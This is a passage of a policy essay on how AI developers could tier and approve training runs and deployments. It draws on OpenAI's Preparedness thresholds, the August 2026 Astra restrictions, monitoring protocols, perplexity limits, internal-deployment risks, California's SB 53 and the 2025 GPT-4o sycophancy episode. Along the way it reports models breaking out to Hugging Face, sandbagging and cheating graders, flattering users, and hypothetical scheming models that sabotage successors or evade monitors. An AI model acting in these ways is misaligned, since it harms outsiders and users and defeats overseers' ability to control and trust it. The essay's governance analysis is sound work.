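| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
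| AI self-improvement | Helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Automates AI research fully |

If a model reaches High capability, OpenAI requires strong security during development. If it reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misuse before release. A model that is High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment, because it might be able to get past the sandboxes and monitoring that the company relies on to control every other risk.

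At the Critical level, safeguards have to cover development even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. The company had not worked out those safeguards when it wrote the policy, and it committed to "halt further development" until it had.

A company could use the High and Critical thresholds to divide models into three capability tiers. A model belongs in the low tier if tests rule out High in every area, and in the medium tier if they rule out Critical in every area but cannot rule out High in at least one. If they cannot rule out Critical in some area, the model belongs in the high tier. This puts the burden of proof on the team that wants a lower tier, which seems right when a mistake could be irreversible.

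The thresholds are worded too vaguely to test against. For example, reviewers could disagree about how many critical systems count as "many". Before a run starts, the company should restate each threshold as a specific test result, such as the model carrying out working attacks on five out of twenty named systems without human help.

### Forecasting from smaller runs

A model's loss is a measure of how badly it predicts text, and it falls fairly smoothly as compute grows, as long as the team keeps to the same methods. The usual formula is:

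loss = floor + A × compute^(−α)

The floor is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The team estimates the floor, A and α from small runs. Suppose three runs of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP end with losses of 0.90, 0.82 and 0.756. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.080 and the second by 0.064, which is four-fifths as much. If the pattern continues, the loss will be about 0.705 at 10^25 and 0.664 at 10^26. For the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run used as an example earlier, the forecast is about 0.68. The small runs together cost about 3% as much compute as the full run. (A real team would want more than three of them.)

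Getting from the loss to a capability tier is much harder, since nobody has a formula that converts a loss of 0.68 into a chance of breaking into a bank. When OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in the Don't Worry About the Vase blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). A team can also run its small models on the hacking tests, but if they all score zero, the scores are little help in predicting how the large model will do. The forecast should therefore be a range, and the top of the range should determine the tier.

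Forecasts based on the calendar are even less reliable. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Someone who extrapolated the old trend in January 2026 would have expected a fall of 0.15 to take nearly seven years, but at the new rate it takes less than one. Epoch AI, a research institute, had already found that progress on three of four measures of AI capability sped up when developers introduced reasoning models.

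Forecasting works best for pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a small change to the tasks or the grader can change what the model learns, so a small run is more useful for spotting bad behaviour than for predicting final ability. If attempts to cheat the grader appear in a short run, the team should expect them in a long one too.

### The starting model as a minimum

Fine-tuning and RL begin with a model the company has already tested, so the new run should get at least that model's tier. Training a model on legal documents for a week is unlikely to remove its knowledge of hacking. If a team thinks its training will remove a dangerous ability, it can apply for a lower tier once tests confirm that the ability is gone.

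A merger of two models takes the higher of its parents' tiers. A model distilled from a larger one should also start with the larger model's tier, even though it will often be less capable. A pre-training run starts from random weights, so it has no parent model to take a tier from. One option is to use the tier of the company's most capable earlier model that took the same compute or less, since training methods rarely get worse.

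This rule covers short, low-compute runs on the company's best model, which a compute tier can easily miss. It also takes only a few seconds to apply, because the software that launches the job can look up the checkpoint's tier. But it sets only a minimum tier. RL in particular can push a model into the next tier, and the team won't know unless someone tests the model during training.

### A run approved in stages

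Suppose a company wants to train its 200-billion-parameter model with RL on software tasks. The plan allows 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 23 days on 10,000 H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed. The model starts in the medium tier, and the reviewers worry that it will become good enough at hacking to enter the high tier. They have 200 realistic hacking tasks and have decided that they could no longer rule out Critical if the model could complete 60% of them.

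The company tests the model at the start, after 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP and then each time the RL compute doubles. It makes two additions to each score:

- A margin of 10 points for abilities that the test fails to draw out. Before the run, a separate team spent two weeks trying to get more out of the starting model with better instructions, better tools and more attempts at each task, and raised its score by 10 points.
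- An allowance for growth before the next test, because the approval of a stage covers the model as it will be at the end of that stage. The allowance is the largest gain between two tests so far, or 5 points (the forecast from smaller runs) if that is higher.

The run continues automatically if the total is below 60%.

| RL compute so far (FLOP) | Score | With margin | Possible by next test | Decision |
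|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% | 35% | Continue |
| 0.5 × 10^24 | 24% | 34% | 39% | Continue |
| 1 × 10^24 | 29% | 39% | 44% | Continue |
| 2 × 10^24 | 35% | 45% | 51% | Continue |
| 4 × 10^24 | 43% | 53% | 61% | Stop and review |

The run stops halfway, while the measured score is still 17 points below the limit. The reviewers can end it there, approve the second half with the safeguards for the high tier, or approve a shorter stage. Going from 4 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP is about a third of a doubling, so it might add 3 points and bring the total to 56%.

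Testing at each doubling makes sense because abilities tend to grow with the percentage increase in compute. But the last doubling takes up half the run, which here means almost twelve days without a test, so the plan should also set a maximum time between tests, perhaps a week. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly combined two triggers: a large gain on automated tests and six months of accumulated fine-tuning.

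Scores are also less certain when a test has fewer tasks. With 200 tasks, chance alone makes a score of 43% uncertain by about 7 points either way. Adding that uncertainty to the scores would not have changed any of the decisions in the table. With 50 tasks, the uncertainty would be about 14 points, and a company that added it to each score would have stopped the run one stage earlier, so using too few tasks can make a developer lose training time.

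The company also has to decide whether to pause the run until the results are in. If testing takes two days and a chip costs $2 an hour, leaving 10,000 chips idle costs about $960,000 per test. The run can reasonably continue during the test when the total is far below the limit, but it should pause when the total is near the limit.

### The Astra restrictions of August 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold to a model in development for the first time. It was already tightening security after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Right after the break-in, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume.

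On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the July break-in. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only as High. OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 August, bases the conclusion on several days of test results and on expert assessments.

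On 18 August, OpenAI described the extent of the slowdown and attributed it to both the break-in and the evidence about Astra.

| Work | Position on 18 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| RL on the latest models intended for deployment | Had stopped for two weeks |
| Largest planned frontier RL run | On hold |
| Smaller training runs and tests | Going ahead, to gather evidence for the largest run |
| Astra training and tests that met the new requirements | Going ahead |
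| A significant number of other research workloads | Paused until staff had moved them to more secure environments |

OpenAI explained in September that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident and included some of Astra's own training. The company gave no end date for the hold on the largest run. Before lifting it, OpenAI wanted to see how smaller runs behaved and whether the safeguards worked. This approach uses smaller runs to forecast a larger run's behaviour as well as its ability.

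The new rules depended on both the model and the type of work. OpenAI required its strictest isolation for anything involving Astra or its specialised cyber models, and for cyber-related work with any model. It required monitoring for RL and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it required monitoring for every use with tools. An approval form could copy this by asking for the model's tier and the type of work separately. The work would then need the stricter of the two sets of safeguards.

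The monitoring system uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

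OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored, though the figure varied widely between workloads. In the earlier RL example, generating the attempts took 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so monitoring them would take about another 10^23. This overhead is a good reason to vary monitoring by tier, since monitoring hundreds of weak models just as heavily would add little safety.

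The 30-minute rule from August did not prevent the slow response in September. If the September alert counted as highest priority, the run continued about two hours longer than the rule allowed. OpenAI seems to have had a sensible rule that staff either did not know about or did not think applied.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its framework exactly. The framework called for a halt to development until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI instead set stricter controls and stopped only the work that did not meet them. This is consistent with the framework if those controls were the Critical standard, but OpenAI did not describe them that way in either August announcement. OpenAI could also argue that a model that might be Critical has not yet reached the threshold. A policy should settle in advance whether "cannot rule out" has the same consequences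 as "has reached".

OpenAI's delay of its Astra model may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). By 1 September, OpenAI had formally designated Astra as Critical and planned to restrict access to its strongest hacking features (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026).

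The case supports applying a new capability tier immediately to work already under way. OpenAI's view of Astra changed within a few days, midway through development. If the tier had applied only to new requests, every existing Astra workload could have continued under approvals that assumed a less capable model. When a model moves up a tier, approvals for all work with it should lapse until someone has checked that the work meets the new requirements.

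### Perplexity as a shared limit

Tiers set by one company do not bind its rivals, so OpenAI proposed the shared checks mentioned earlier. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman and published on 30 November 2026, tied these checks to limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

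OpenAI suggested perplexity as a common measure, alongside other tests. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case for it eight days earlier as the company's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and its logarithm is the loss discussed above:

log-perplexity = −(average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower values are better, so a model crosses a limit by falling below it. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists Pachocki's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, a model at 0.99 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a model at 0.76 about 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70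 and 0.68.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a limit because it falls when a developer finds a more efficient training method as well as when it uses more chips. Measuring perplexity throughout pre-training also takes little compute. A model probably has less opportunity to underperform deliberately when predicting text before RL than when attempting a hacking task.

The main weakness of a perplexity limit is that it leaves out most of what happens after pre-training. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, despite being released almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed the whole shift to reasoning models in between. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes another possible gap, METR's hypothesis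 that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. This might explain why OpenAI's perplexity suddenly improved faster in 2026 while broader capability indexes stayed on trend.

Comparing models from different companies is also difficult, because each company splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte file into 300 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80, while another splits it into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.90. The first has the lower loss per token, but its total loss on the file is 240, against 225 for the second, so the second predicts the file better. Measuring loss per byte would solve this problem. The companies would also need common test data that none of them had trained on. OpenAI used a small sample of its own source code, which it could not easily share with competitors, so an outside body would probably have to keep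 a secret test set.

Anthropic responded within two weeks of Pachocki's post with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but warned that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considered the whole proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Downes has a point for now, because there is no first limit yet. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI also has not said who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

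Inside a company, perplexity is more useful for deciding when to test a model than for setting its tier. The team would record the forecast perplexity for each checkpoint in its plan. If the actual perplexity fell well below the forecast, the company would run the capability tests earlier. An RL run would need capability tests regardless, since the starting model's perplexity would reveal little about what RL had added.

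### Saturated tests, hidden ability and self-grading

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Suppose models can handle tasks that take a skilled person four hours, and the hardest tasks in a test take 32 hours. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, they will be able to do the hardest tasks after three doublings, or one year.

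A model that fails an easy hacking test is probably not dangerous, but passing doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. Once models saturate the easy tests by passing them all, the company can no longer use those tests to rule out the higher tier. It then has to pay for harder tests and expert trials, or accept the stricter safeguards. Putting a model in the higher tier by default gives the team that wants to train it a reason to help pay for better tests.

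Models may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework calls for test methods that overcome this, or for a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. In the staged run, the model completed 86 of 200 tasks at the last test. Suppose its written reasoning shows that it suspected a test in 30 of its failures. Counting those as successes gives 116 out of 200, or 58%, and adding the 10-point margin puts the result over the limit.

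Outsiders have tried checks of this kind. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. The method fails if a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. In that case, a company could briefly fine-tune a copy of the model on similar tasks and check whether its score rises more than so little training should produce.

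The objection I would be slowest to dismiss in a company's position is self-grading.

The developer writes the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the results and loses money if the results require it to stop. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, concedes that the leading companies largely set their own rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* describes such slowdowns as fragile for this reason, since no referee enforces them.

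OpenAI can apply its thresholds leniently. One sign of Critical self-improvement is that, for several months, AI produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI defines neither "generation" nor "several months". OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI, among other conditions, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

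In August 2026 OpenAI graded itself strictly and accepted costly delays, which counts in its favour. But the announcement came weeks after a public break-in, and announcing that a model may be exceptionally good at hacking also advertises it. A harder test would be a score just over the limit that nobody outside the company knew about.

A company can make generous grading harder by having one team train the model and another test it, and by giving outside evaluators enough access to repeat the most important tests. It should also fix the limits, margins and test tasks before the run starts. Raising a limit while a run is approaching it should require at least the same approval as the run itself.

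## Setting tiers by audience

A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help fifty security engineers repair their own company's systems. If the company offers the same model to 500 million people, and one in a million of them wants to attack somebody, 500 of its customers are would-be attackers. The model gets the same score on a hacking test in both cases, so an approval scheme also has to take the audience into account.

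Besides the number of users, that measure depends on what the model can do, what safeguards it has, and whether the company can withdraw it. A model in a chat window needs a person to act on its answers, while a model that can edit training code may be able to alter its own successor. Public versions usually refuse dangerous requests, but researchers also work with "helpful-only" versions, which refuse nothing. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a copy that a stranger has downloaded.

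### From isolated research to downloadable weights

Most models pass through at least some of the audiences in this table. The numbers of users are illustrative.

| Audience | Users | What the model can usually reach | If the company changes its mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated research | One team | A closed test environment | Stop the job |
| A few named staff | 10 to 50 | Whatever those people give it | Withdraw access in minutes |
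| All staff | Thousands | Company code, messages and internal tools | Withdraw access and check the work already done |
| Automated internal agents | Few people or none, but perhaps thousands of copies | Shared code, training jobs and company secrets | Stop the agents, then find and undo their changes |
| Selected outside partners | Dozens of organisations | The partners' own systems | Withdraw access, though partners keep the outputs |
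| General public | Hundreds of millions | Users' questions, and sometimes their files and accounts | Restore the old version, though effects on people remain |
| Downloadable weights | Unknown | Anything the new owner connects | Nothing |

Each successive audience generally exposes more people to the model, but it doesn't necessarily increase what the model can do to the company. A member of the public who chats with a model can't use it to rewrite the developer's monitoring software, whereas an internal agent with no human user might be able to.

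OpenAI's reviews before staff use and before release cover the two largest steps in widening a model's use. But "staff use" includes everything from a chat window to an agent that starts training jobs, so a company also needs to approve changes within that stage. Giving an existing agent a new permission should count as a change even if its weights stay the same.

### The risks of internal deployment

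Developers usually use the most capable models internally before anyone outside can. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study for the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued that this period appeared to lack governance.

One of their arguments is that a developer makes its public products safe partly to protect its reputation and keep its customers, and that these reasons are weaker when the only users are its own staff. Safeguards also tend to make a model less useful, so staff may press for lighter ones. A model that helps with research needs computing power, access to internal code and perhaps permission to merge its own work. The study warns that, without deliberate limits, such a model could end up able to change its own weights or oversight, or those of its successors.

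Internal use can also last a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The gap may have narrowed since then. METR estimated in 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. One is that a company unknowingly automates AI research with a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model could then plant flaws in later models or sabotage the safety research meant to catch it. The other is that AI research speeds up so much out of public view that a company or a few people within it gain enormous power before governments notice.

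By the study's own account, much of this was speculative, since there was no public evidence of what internal models could reach. Some has since appeared. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that within days of the breakout at Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar ones. The models that broke into Hugging Face had no outside users, so a scheme that counted only users would have put them in its lowest tier. These incidents show that an internal model can harm outsiders. They are much weaker evidence that a model would secretly sabotage its successors, and they have no bearing on the concentration of power.

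Stix and colleagues recommend that developers test a model for scheming and for the ability to evade control before staff begin to use it. A written policy would then set out which people and AI systems may use the model, and for what. For example, security researchers might have full access and the sales team little or none. The company could also limit the share of critical code that the model writes without human review.

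An internal deployment team would run the tests and apply the limits, and a separate board, preferably of outside experts, would decide whether to allow internal use. That board would be a full change authority, unlike OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The study also recommends that companies share test results with selected government agencies and plan with them for emergencies.

The study recommends narrowing access as models become more capable. This makes accidents and theft less likely but, as the study partly acknowledges, it also leaves fewer people who could notice misuse. If only the chief executive and two colleagues can use the company's best model, hardly anyone would notice if they misused it. An employee who controls the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each request, could tell the model to favour the employee's own interests. Someone outside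 a small group of users should therefore always know who is in it and be able to read the logs.

### Users, permissions and reversibility

The approval form should record users, permissions and reversibility separately. The audience tier can then be the highest of the three entries. The limits below are a starting point, and a small company might want lower ones.

| Entry | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
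| Users: people, or copies running without a person | Up to 50 | 51 to 10,000 | More than 10,000 |
| Permissions | Works only with what users give it, or in a closed environment | Can use the internet or internal tools, but a person approves each change to a shared system | Can change shared code, training jobs, monitoring or security settings without a person approving each change |
| Reversibility | The company can stop all use within an hour and undo the effects | The company can stop all use, but some effects remain | The company cannot stop all use |

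A public chatbot with no tools and a group of 200 internal coding agents that merge their own work both end up in the high tier, but they need different reviewers. The chatbot is high on users and low on permissions, while the agents are medium on users and high on permissions. Both are medium on reversibility. A security engineer should review the agents' access, and someone who understands how the chatbot might affect lonely or unwell people should review the chatbot. If the form recorded only the final tier, the approver would not know which of these experts to ask.

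Someone should also test the permissions entry before the work starts. In September 2026 OpenAI wrongly believed that a model in training could not reach the live internet, so a form filled in honestly would have contained the same error.

Any release of weights should count as irreversible, however few people receive them at first. If a developer sends the weights to ten partners and each has a 1% chance a year of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak within a year is almost 10%. With fifty partners, it is about 40%. An exception is reasonable if the partner can use the model only on hardware the developer controls.

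A release can be irreversible without being dangerous. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) waives its security commitments for a model that is less capable than one already available for download. Publishing the weights of such a model probably gives attackers little they don't already have. But anyone who downloads it can fine-tune it and strip out its refusals, so the developer should try both before deciding that the release is harmless.

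### What the law requires for internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is in force and covers internal use, though fairly lightly. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company does not need the public report that accompanies a release.

Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, but they don't need the state's approval at any point.

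Quarterly summaries are slow for this purpose. A model that spends two months in internal use before release has a one in three chance of becoming public before the next summary is due, if its timing is unrelated to the reporting dates.

SB 53 requires developers to describe their risk reviews for "extensive internal use" but does not define the term. A company could define it as any internal use in the medium or high audience tier. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is narrower. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, only "in some cases", internal models that might circumvent oversight. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers important internal agents.

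The Hugging Face break-in did not trigger the Californian law. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin reports that developers would have to watch for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would have covered the July incident, but it would not cover a model that sabotaged only its own developer's training code.

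California may go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on 18 November for state safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations are not yet law. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), Californian bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed them up, and a US Justice Department task force is targeting the state's AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

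Developers that sign the EU's code commit to more than California requires. They promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. They also promise to run lighter tests at trigger points along the way, and may define those points by who has access to the model and what the model can reach. But the first full risk assessment is not due until the model goes on the market (Samwald et al.), and by then staff may have been using it for months. Developers must describe in their report to regulators how they have used the model, including to build or evaluate other models.

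The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. It is a way to comply with the AI Act, but it is unclear whether the Act covers internal use. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) presents arguments on both sides. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which could include using the system internally. But the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. It also exempts models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

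That last exemption looks hard to claim for an agent that helps build the company's next commercial model. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a developer with employees in Europe would be prudent to assume that the Act covers those employees' use of its models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

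OpenAI had combined several modest changes intended to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward in reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial alone. Together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings pushed the model toward agreement.

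The update generally scored well on the standard question sets, including those for behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares people given the new version with the rest. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the test results, and it decided to launch the update.

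By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of it, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In IT terms, the new prompt was an emergency change and the restoration was a rollback. The rollback worked well technically, but it could not undo whatever people had done over the weekend on the model's advice.

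An IT department might well have classed this update as a standard change. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year, so the work met ServiceNow's three conditions of being frequent, following familiar steps and having a record of success. But each update used different training, so the approval of one was weak grounds for approving the next. OpenAI expected the effect of this update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance.

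The size of an edit is a poor guide to its class. One extra reward signal changed how the model behaved with hundreds of millions of people, and a single sentence in a system prompt can do the same, as xAI found with its Grok model. A complete retraining of a model that three researchers use in a closed environment affects almost nobody. The form should list the number of people who will encounter the changed behaviour before the size of the change.

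OpenAI afterwards concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and changed its launch approvals. Someone now has to explicitly approve the model's behaviour for each launch, and problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a launch even when the A/B test looks good. Previously, the tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also added sycophancy tests, planned to let volunteers try some models early, and promised to announce even subtle updates.

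The most useful of these changes is probably to let someone block a launch based on human judgement. The expert testers had noticed something, but they could only advise, and decision-makers rarely give a vague worry more weight than good metrics. A policy should name a person who can delay a launch because of such a worry, at least long enough for someone to design a test for it.

### Approving an audience in steps

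In a staged rollout, the company gives a new version to a small share of users and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Samwald and colleagues list this as an example of a safeguard, with access limited to vetted users and downloadable weights held back at first. An approver can authorise the first stage and set out what staff must measure, how long the stage lasts and which results would stop it.

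Larger stages reveal rarer harms. If a harm affects a share r of users, the company needs about 3/r users for a 95% chance of at least one case. For a product with 500 million users:

| Share of users | People | Rarest harm likely to produce a case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 1% | 5 million | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 10% | 50 million | 1 in 17 million |

These figures are optimistic, because someone still has to notice the case and connect it to the model. GPT-4o had in effect passed a first stage, an A/B test with real users. The test measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery, so adding more users would have made the misleading result more precise without correcting it.

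A slower rollout might still have helped. OpenAI expanded the release from the first users to all users in about a day, but didn't see the problem until Sunday. If it had stopped at 1% of users over the weekend, about 5 million people would have had the new version instead of hundreds of millions. There would also have been fewer public complaints, so staff would have had to look for them.

Staging works badly when harm appears slowly. Suppose a company moves from 1% of users to 10%, 50% and 100% at three-day intervals, so that everyone has the new version by day nine. If people need a month of daily use to become emotionally dependent on it, the first cases appear on day 30, three weeks after the full release. Making each stage last a month would delay the full release by three months, which few companies would accept for a routine update.

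A less demanding precaution is to leave a random 1% of users on the old version for six months and compare the two groups. This doesn't protect the other 99%, but it gives the company a fair chance of discovering the harm and correcting the next version. It isn't an option when the update repairs a serious fault, because the old version has to be safe enough to keep running.

Harm can also be slow to appear when a model is used only inside the company. A coding agent could introduce a flaw in its first week that nobody triggers for a year, so a month of use by fifty staff without incident is weak evidence that the agent is ready to work unsupervised. Before widening the agent's permissions, the approver should have an engineer from another team review a random sample of the code it has written.

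## Combining the tiers into one approval class

A request now has three tiers, for compute, capability and audience, but it needs a single class because the class determines who must approve it. A company could average the three tiers or take the highest. It could also ask a fixed list of questions about each request and let any one answer raise the class.

### Why averages hide danger

Suppose a company rates each training run from 1 to 5 on compute, audience and capability, then averages the ratings. A researcher wants to fine-tune the company's most dangerous model for an hour and share the result with one colleague. If only that hour's compute counts, the request is rated 1 for compute, 1 for audience and 5 for capability, an average of 2.3. A routine update to a customer-service model, rated 2 for compute, 3 for audience and 2 for capability, has the same average. Counting capability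 twice raises the researcher's average to 3.0, still only the middle of the scale.

Multiplying the ratings is worse, because the researcher's request scores 1 × 1 × 5 = 5, while a request rated 2 on all three scores 8.

Car manufacturers have ranked possible faults by scoring each one from 1 to 10 for its severity, how often it would occur and how hard it would be to detect, then multiplying the three scores. Quality Digest (2020) compares a fault that scores 10, 8 and 3 with one that scores 3, 8 and 10. Both come to 240, but the first can kill a customer and the second is at worst a minor annoyance. The old method also required attention to any fault with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total. The industry's newer manual replaces the multiplication with a table that gives severity the most weight.

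A low rating on one measure often doesn't reduce the danger indicated by a high rating on another. Having only two users makes misuse by the public less likely, but the weights are just as useful to a thief.

### Taking the highest tier

US government agencies rate the harm they would suffer if a computer system lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system. *Selecting security control baselines*, which reproduces federal security guidance, calls this the "high water mark". A public website with no secrets still counts as high-impact if a false entry could do serious damage.

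This works well for choosing security controls, because an agency sets the level for a system and then keeps it for a long time, but an approval class has to be set for every change. With three measures and three tiers there are 27 possible combinations, and 19 of them include at least one high tier. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, only four combinations average 2.5 or more. The company's largest model is already in the high compute tier, so a fix to its date formatting would go to the same people as its public release. Those people would soon have as little time per request as the boards at British banks.

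The highest tier also leaves out anything the three measures don't cover. For example, training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can leave all three tiers unchanged.

### How a nuclear plant decides

American nuclear plants have a similar problem. Everything at a plant is close to something very dangerous, so if approval depended on the level of danger, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would have to approve every new valve. Under 10 CFR 50.59, whether a change needs NRC approval depends instead on what it adds to the dangers that the operator has already analysed.

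Each plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it has to withstand. According to the text in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator can make a change without prior approval only if the change doesn't alter the technical specifications in the licence and meets none of eight criteria. Approval is necessary if the change would do any of the following:

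- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident covered in the report, or in its consequences (two criteria)
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction in important equipment, or in its consequences (two criteria)
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result (two criteria)
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
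- depart from the report's methods of analysis

The inspection guidance in the NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) requires operators to apply each criterion separately, so they can't justify a more frequent accident by arguing that it will be milder. They must also assess changes separately unless the changes depend on each other, so they can't offset a change that reduces safety with an unrelated one that adds it. Staff can screen out purely administrative changes early, but they must do the full evaluation unless they can conclude that a change has no adverse effect.

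An AI developer could use the model's safety case in place of the safety analysis report. A reviewer would then ask whether a change could make the model fail in a way the safety case doesn't cover. That question is easier to answer than whether the change is "high risk", and a small fix can pass even if the model is dangerous.

The criterion about methods is also worth copying, since a company could otherwise lower a model's tier by switching to a hacking test that rates it as less capable. The nuclear rule allows a new method without approval if the results are essentially the same or conservative, which NRC takes to mean closer to the limit. By the same logic, a developer's staff could freely adopt a test that rates models as more capable but would need approval for one that rates them as less capable.

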